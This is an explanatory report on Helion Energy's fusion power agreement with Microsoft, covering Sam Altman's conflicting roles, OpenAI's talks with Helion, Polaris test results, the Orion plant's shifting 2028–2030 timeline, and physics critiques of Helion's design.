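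Wind and solar remain far larger than either. Microsoft's *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative* reports 40 gigawatts of new renewable supply contracted since 2020, of which 19 gigawatts are already running. Helion's 50 megawatts is about 0.1% of the contracted total.

Google also agreed to buy fusion power in 2025, contracting for 200 MW from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company that plans a plant in Virginia. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), this is one of several agreements between the two companies. Google's purchase is four times the size of Microsoft's, and its supplier has a later target date, in the early 2030s. Commonwealth is building a tokamak and, like Helion, signed a customer before producing net electricity. Google has no connection to Helion through Altman, yet it made a larger purchase of the same kind, so Microsoft's interest in fusion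 needs no special explanation involving him.

### Sam Altman's roles

When Helion and Microsoft signed the 2023 deal, Altman was Helion's chairman and largest investor and also the head of OpenAI, in which Microsoft had just agreed to invest billions of dollars. Helion told the Washington Post that he may have taken part in negotiating the agreement but that it had been in the works for years.

Kirtley's account of talks from about 2018 supports the second half of that answer, because those talks began before Altman's $375 million investment in 2021 and Microsoft's multibillion-dollar deal with OpenAI in 2023. But Altman, whose goodwill mattered to Microsoft, could still have pushed for the deal late in the talks. The deal's small size fits either explanation, since it made the purchase easy to justify on its merits and also cheap as a favour. No public evidence shows that Altman pressed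 Microsoft to sign or that Microsoft signed to please him.

The conflict became harder to manage once OpenAI wanted to do business with Helion. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 and said holding both roles had become untenable, according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). He kept his financial interest and said he would stay out of negotiations between the companies.

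GeekWire reported that Altman, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against him, confirmed that he owned about a third of Helion, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025. Investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion in June 2026, so his stake is now worth around $5 billion if he still holds about a third. He said his recusal at OpenAI applied to "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", which leaves open whether he could take part in earlier discussions.

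In a May 2026 letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) raised potential conflicts of interest in OpenAI's dealings with Helion. The letter cited press reports that he had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, at a valuation of about $35 billion, and that the proposal had unnerved some employees. These reports give no direct evidence of why Microsoft signed in 2023.

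OpenAI's talks with Helion involve far more power than Microsoft's agreement. Axios reported in March 2026 that the talks centred on 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035, and that OpenAI could secure 12.5% of Helion's production at first. Supplying 5 gigawatts would take 100 plants the size of the one Helion is building for Microsoft. If those 5 gigawatts were also 12.5% of Helion's output, Helion would need 800 such plants by 2030.

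The talks covered only a basic framework and left many conditions open, including where Helion would produce the power. Altman testified that a 2024 agreement gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power from Helion in the future. He also testified that he knew of a second agreement, from March 2026, but not its details. OpenAI had not yet bought or received any electricity from Helion.

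## 2024 to 2026: building the plant and moving the date for full power

Helion started Polaris at the end of 2024, the year it had planned to produce electricity with the machine. Polaris is 19 metres long, and Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* describes it as the company's final prototype. The next machine, Orion, is the plant that is to supply Microsoft. Helion had at most four years to learn what it needed from Polaris, finish Orion's design and build the plant.

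### Site work begins, July 2025

In July 2025 Helion began work on the site of its Orion plant in Malaga, Washington, on land it leases from the county's public electricity utility. Helion (2025) said the work kept it "on track" to deliver electricity from fusion to Microsoft by 2028. The state's environmental review had found that the project would do no significant harm if Helion took certain precautions, but the company still needed permits to build and run the fusion machine itself. Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, welcomed the start of work and added that "the path to commercial fusion is still unfolding".

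Outside experts doubted the date, as they had in 2023. In *Startup begins work on US fusion power plant. Yes, fusion* (Behr and Marshall, 2025), Mike Campbell, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, praised Helion's work but said he would be "happily surprised" if it delivered power by 2028. Brian Wirth of the University of Tennessee was sceptical because it was unclear whether Helion had consistently got more energy out than it put in. Shon Hiatt, who teaches business at the University of Southern California, thought that without government support, fusion companies were decades from competing on price with gas or conventional nuclear plants. Hiatt could be right even if Orion starts on time, because a working first plant can still lose money.

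Finished foundations and office buildings are little evidence of whether a fusion machine will work. The more important forecast that summer was for Polaris, which Helion hoped would demonstrate electricity from fusion as soon as 2025. In May 2026 Helion still listed that demonstration among its remaining tasks.

### Polaris reaches 150 million degrees

In January 2026 Helion ran Polaris on deuterium and tritium and heated its plasma to 150 million degrees Celsius. Helion (2026) announced both results in February as firsts for a privately funded machine. Government-funded tokamaks had already burned the same fuel in the 1990s.

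According to Helion's *How we conducted and measured D-T fusion*, the company runs the easier deuterium-tritium fuel to check its physics models, instruments and radiation safety before it moves to hotter plasmas. The neutrons from this fuel carry over five times the energy of those from deuterium alone.

The temperature claim has some outside support. Ryan McBride, a University of Michigan professor who reviewed data from the machine's instruments, said he saw evidence of deuterium–tritium fusion and of temperatures above 150 million degrees. His comment appeared in Helion's own announcement, which gave no figure for the fusion energy in each pulse or the electricity recovered.

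Polaris was 50% hotter than Trenta, Helion's previous prototype, but still short of the 200 million degrees that Kirtley gives for deuterium and helium-3. In Kirtley and Milroy's model, Polaris is hot enough to break even if the electrons stay much cooler than the ions, which puts the threshold at 116 million degrees. Otherwise the threshold is about 230 million degrees, which Polaris has not reached.

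The results also do not show how often a machine can repeat its pulses. A plant firing once a second would fire more than 31 million times a year. Trenta fired 10,000 pulses in its whole test programme, which such a plant would match in less than three hours. Scientific American reports that Helion has replaced research-grade switches with solid-state ones meant to survive hundreds of millions of pulses. That would be enough for several years at one pulse a second. Helion also has to find materials that can withstand the radiation and the repeated magnetic shocks.

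In February Kirtley told Fortune (2026) that Helion was still on schedule for "first electrons to the grid in 2028", though he called the milestone aggressive and said it would be hard. Helion had not begun assembling Orion's fusion machine, which needed more engineering and design work.

### Tiny Merge and the unfinished design

Some of that work concerns the first steps of the process, in which the machine forms two plasma rings and joins them. In May 2026 GeekWire reported that Helion was building Tiny Merge, a test machine about 8 feet long and less than one-eighth the size of Polaris, to study these steps. Manav Singh, Helion's director of electrical engineering, said the company had explored them with earlier prototypes but new results had raised further questions.

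A small machine costs less to run and is quicker to change, so Helion can try more ideas on it. The company planned to start it by the end of summer 2026, which would leave about two years to apply what it learned to Orion's final design. Building the machine was sensible, but it also showed that three years after signing with Microsoft, Helion had not settled how its plant would carry out a basic step of the cycle.

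Tiny Merge can test how plasma rings form and join, but a ring that is stable there might not be stable at Orion's size. Physicists describe the size of such a ring, called a field-reversed configuration (FRC), by a number called s, which is roughly how many ion orbits fit between the ring's centre and its edge. When s is low, the ions' wide orbits help keep the ring stable. Helion acknowledges that s rises as the plasma gets larger and that the ring can then become less stable. It plans to compensate by making the plasma longer, which helps it resist tipping over, although a plasma that is too long can break apart.

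### Licences and new money

In June 2026 Washington's Department of Health granted Helion licences for Orion's radioactive materials and its radioactive emissions to the air. World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026) reports that the licences confirm the company has the facilities, trained staff and safety programmes it needs. Kirtley said they made Helion the first company with regulatory approval to operate a fusion power plant. The licences remove a possible cause of delay, but they concern safety and don't depend on whether the machine can produce electricity.

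By then Helion had finished Orion's assembly and office building. The county had approved the building for the fusion machine in October 2025, and early earthwork for it was under way. Helion was still working toward an agreement with the county utility to connect Orion to the grid, which the plant needs in order to deliver power to Microsoft.

Investors meanwhile came to value Helion much more highly. In January 2025 it raised $425 million at a valuation of about $5.4 billion, according to a Reuters headline in Helion's *Newsroom*. In June 2026 it raised another $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to Proctor (2026) in *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*. Stiffler reported that Helion added $35 million in September, bringing the round to $500 million.

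The valuation nearly tripled in 17 months, but the June investors bought only about 3% of the company. They could reasonably have paid that price even if they thought failure was likely, because the business could become enormous. They may also have seen test data that Helion doesn't publish.

In 2021 investors committed $1.7 billion that Helion would receive only if it met specific milestones, according to a TechCrunch summary in Helion's *News & media*. Little or none of that money appears to have arrived, unless investors paid it as part of the later rounds. The $577 million raised by 2023 and the rounds of $425 million and $465 million add up to $1.47 billion, which is close to the $1.5 billion total that Neuhauser gave in September 2026.

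### The new date for full power

Helion changed its public schedule during 2026. Neuhauser found that the company had removed from its website a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant* now gives 2028 as the date for "initial operations", a phrase it doesn't define. It also uses the phrase to describe the 2023 agreement with Microsoft, although the 2023 announcement said the plant would be "online".

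That summer Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told the FusionX conference in Boston that "in no universe" would Orion reach its full 50 megawatts (MW) in 2028, and acknowledged that full power would not come before 2029 or 2030. Helion had never planned full power for 2028, so ruling out that year was not itself a delay. About a year after the deal, Helion's Andrew Proffitt had described the plan as first power in 2028 and the full 50 MW in 2029, according to Commercial Fusion. Siebens added 2030 as a possible date. In November, Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants from the Next* (2026) gave Helion's new timeline as full power by the end of 2030.

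| Step | Plan in 2023 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris produces electricity from fusion | 2024 | Still to be demonstrated in May |
| Orion starts | Online by 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028 |
| Orion sends power to the grid | By 2028 | 2028, according to Kirtley in February; Helion later dropped the forecast from its website |
| Orion reaches 50 MW | After a one-year ramp-up, so by the end of 2029 | By the end of 2030 |

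Helion has kept the 2028 start date but now promises less for it. It has delayed its target date for full power by a year, so a plant that starts at the end of 2028 could take up to two years to reach full power and still meet the schedule, instead of one.

Siebens also said the contract requires Orion at least to "be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028". Neuhauser notes that it is unclear whether this includes supplying electricity. Orion has to charge its capacitors before every pulse, so it could be connected to the grid and firing regularly while drawing more power than it returned. That might meet the requirement as Siebens described it, but it would not meet the deadline for putting power on the grid that a Helion spokesperson described in 2023.

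Her account includes no deadline for reaching 50 MW. If the contract has none, Helion could reach full power in 2030 without owing a penalty for the delay. But she was describing a minimum requirement, and the contract may contain other requirements. Neither company has announced a change to the contract's terms, and both declined to comment on Neuhauser's story.

The cause of the delay is also unclear. Most likely, Polaris fell behind and left Orion's design unfinished, since Helion had planned for the prototype to produce electricity four years before the plant started. Heatmap News adds that even the 2030 date depends heavily on growing government support. Kirtley wants Congress to extend a tax credit for clean manufacturing that starts to phase out in 2030. He also wants it to build on the 2022 law that subsidises US semiconductor production, because Helion's machines need many high-voltage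 switches. Such help could make parts cheaper and easier to get, but Helion would still have to work out how to merge the plasma rings.

### From net electricity to electricity from fusion

Helion has also lowered its stated goal for Polaris, from the net electricity it forecast in 2021 to any measurable electricity from fusion. The company says the industry measures "net" in different ways, so the term "created more confusion than clarity". That is a fair point, because a result can look positive or negative depending on whether the calculation includes only the plasma, the whole machine or the whole plant. Neuhauser objects that net electricity is a commonly used term for the milestone every fusion developer is pursuing. A fusion analyst told him that the old and new goals were "two pretty different things".

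Helion could have kept the stricter goal and easily defined it using its own test, which compares the energy stored in Polaris's capacitors before and after each pulse. If the capacitors held more energy afterwards, the pulse would have produced net electricity by that measure, even if others defined it differently.

The new goal is still demanding. If a pulse starts with 50 megajoules (MJ) and the machine recovers 95% of it, the capacitors get back 47.5 MJ without any fusion. If fusion added 0.05 MJ to the plasma, the amount returned would rise by only about 0.1%. Helion has to measure the capacitors' voltage precisely enough to detect such a difference and show that fusion caused it. Success would prove for the first time that direct energy recovery works on fusion energy, but the machine in this example would still lose almost 2.5 MJ with every pulse.

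### The dispute over the physics

Helion publishes very little peer-reviewed data on how its plasmas perform, so critics have to argue mostly from theory. "They don't publish, and that's a stance they take," Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American. He considers direct energy recovery a real advantage if it works, but says it is hard to assess Helion's progress without more data. Helion replies that it shares some results through papers, conferences and regulatory filings, and keeps other data private because it is developing a commercial product.

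The sharpest critic is John Slough, whose research led to Helion and whom Scientific American counts among the company's co-founders, though he has since split with it. Slough argues that firing two rings of plasma together at extreme speed and then compressing them causes a "catastrophic" loss of flux, the trapped magnetic field that holds the plasma together. Without that field, the plasma would escape before enough of it had fused. He also considers it physically implausible that Helion's design could reach the heat and confinement needed to fuse helium-3.

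Kirtley answers that Slough relies on "dated" one-dimensional models that ignore the speed of the pulses, and that many instabilities don't have time to grow. Helion says its plasmas have lasted more than a millisecond, which partly supports him, but a ring that survives that long may still leak too much of its field under full compression. The merging simulations that Belova and colleagues published in 2025 can't resolve the dispute because they assumed the plasma was symmetrical around the tube's axis, so they could not show a ring tipping over. Tiny Merge should provide better evidence on merging.

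A ring that stays intact must also keep its ions hot. In February 2026, Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics in Germany and his colleagues addressed this problem in a published comment on Kirtley and Milroy's paper. Merging heats mainly the ions, which then pass energy to the cooler electrons when they collide. Hot electrons radiate energy away and take up part of the pressure that the magnetic field can hold, without fusing themselves.

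Hot electrons can greatly reduce fusion power. An equal mix of deuterium and helium-3 contains three electrons for every two nuclei, so if the electrons are as hot as the nuclei, they account for 60% of the pressure. The field can then hold only 40% as many nuclei as it could with cold electrons. Because fusion depends on pairs of nuclei meeting, its power falls to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the cold-electron value. Lackner's group concluded that once these collisions are included, the requirements become "much more demanding" than Kirtley and Milroy suggested.

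Helion does not deny that the electrons heat up. It says the question is whether the pulse can produce fusion and recover the energy before the ions and electrons reach the same temperature, and that Lackner's analysis leaves out the timing of its pulses. Helion's conference abstract *Fundamental theory of sub-ignition heating mechanisms in thermonuclear field reversed configuration systems* argues that rapid compression allows ions and electrons to have different temperatures.

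By a rough calculation with the standard formula, collisions would remove most of the temperature difference between the ions and electrons within a few tenths of a millisecond. This assumes a deuterium plasma with ions at 150 million degrees and electrons a third as hot, held by a 15-tesla field like that of Polaris. Helion says it needs to confine its plasma for hundreds of microseconds to milliseconds, which is as long or longer. The plasma spends only part of that time at full compression, which helps Helion, but the company can't assume that the electrons will stay cooler than the ions.

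In a 2026 paper, Neuhauser reports, the French plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas found that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. The losses in Helion's design include heat in the conductors and switches, radiation, and plasma that hits the walls. Nicolas told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he admitted he was more pessimistic than most about electricity from any company's fusion machine.

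Helion responds that older estimates of energy recovery came from less efficient machines, and that recent work projects recovery above 95%. Higher recovery could make up for a slight shortfall in fusion output. By the formula given earlier, a 50 MJ pulse with 95% recovery needs about 2.6 MJ of fusion energy to break even. If fusion supplied only a hundredth of that, the machine would have to recover 99.95% of the energy, which no Helion projection approaches. Helion could answer Nicolas most quickly by publishing how much fusion energy Polaris produces per pulse.
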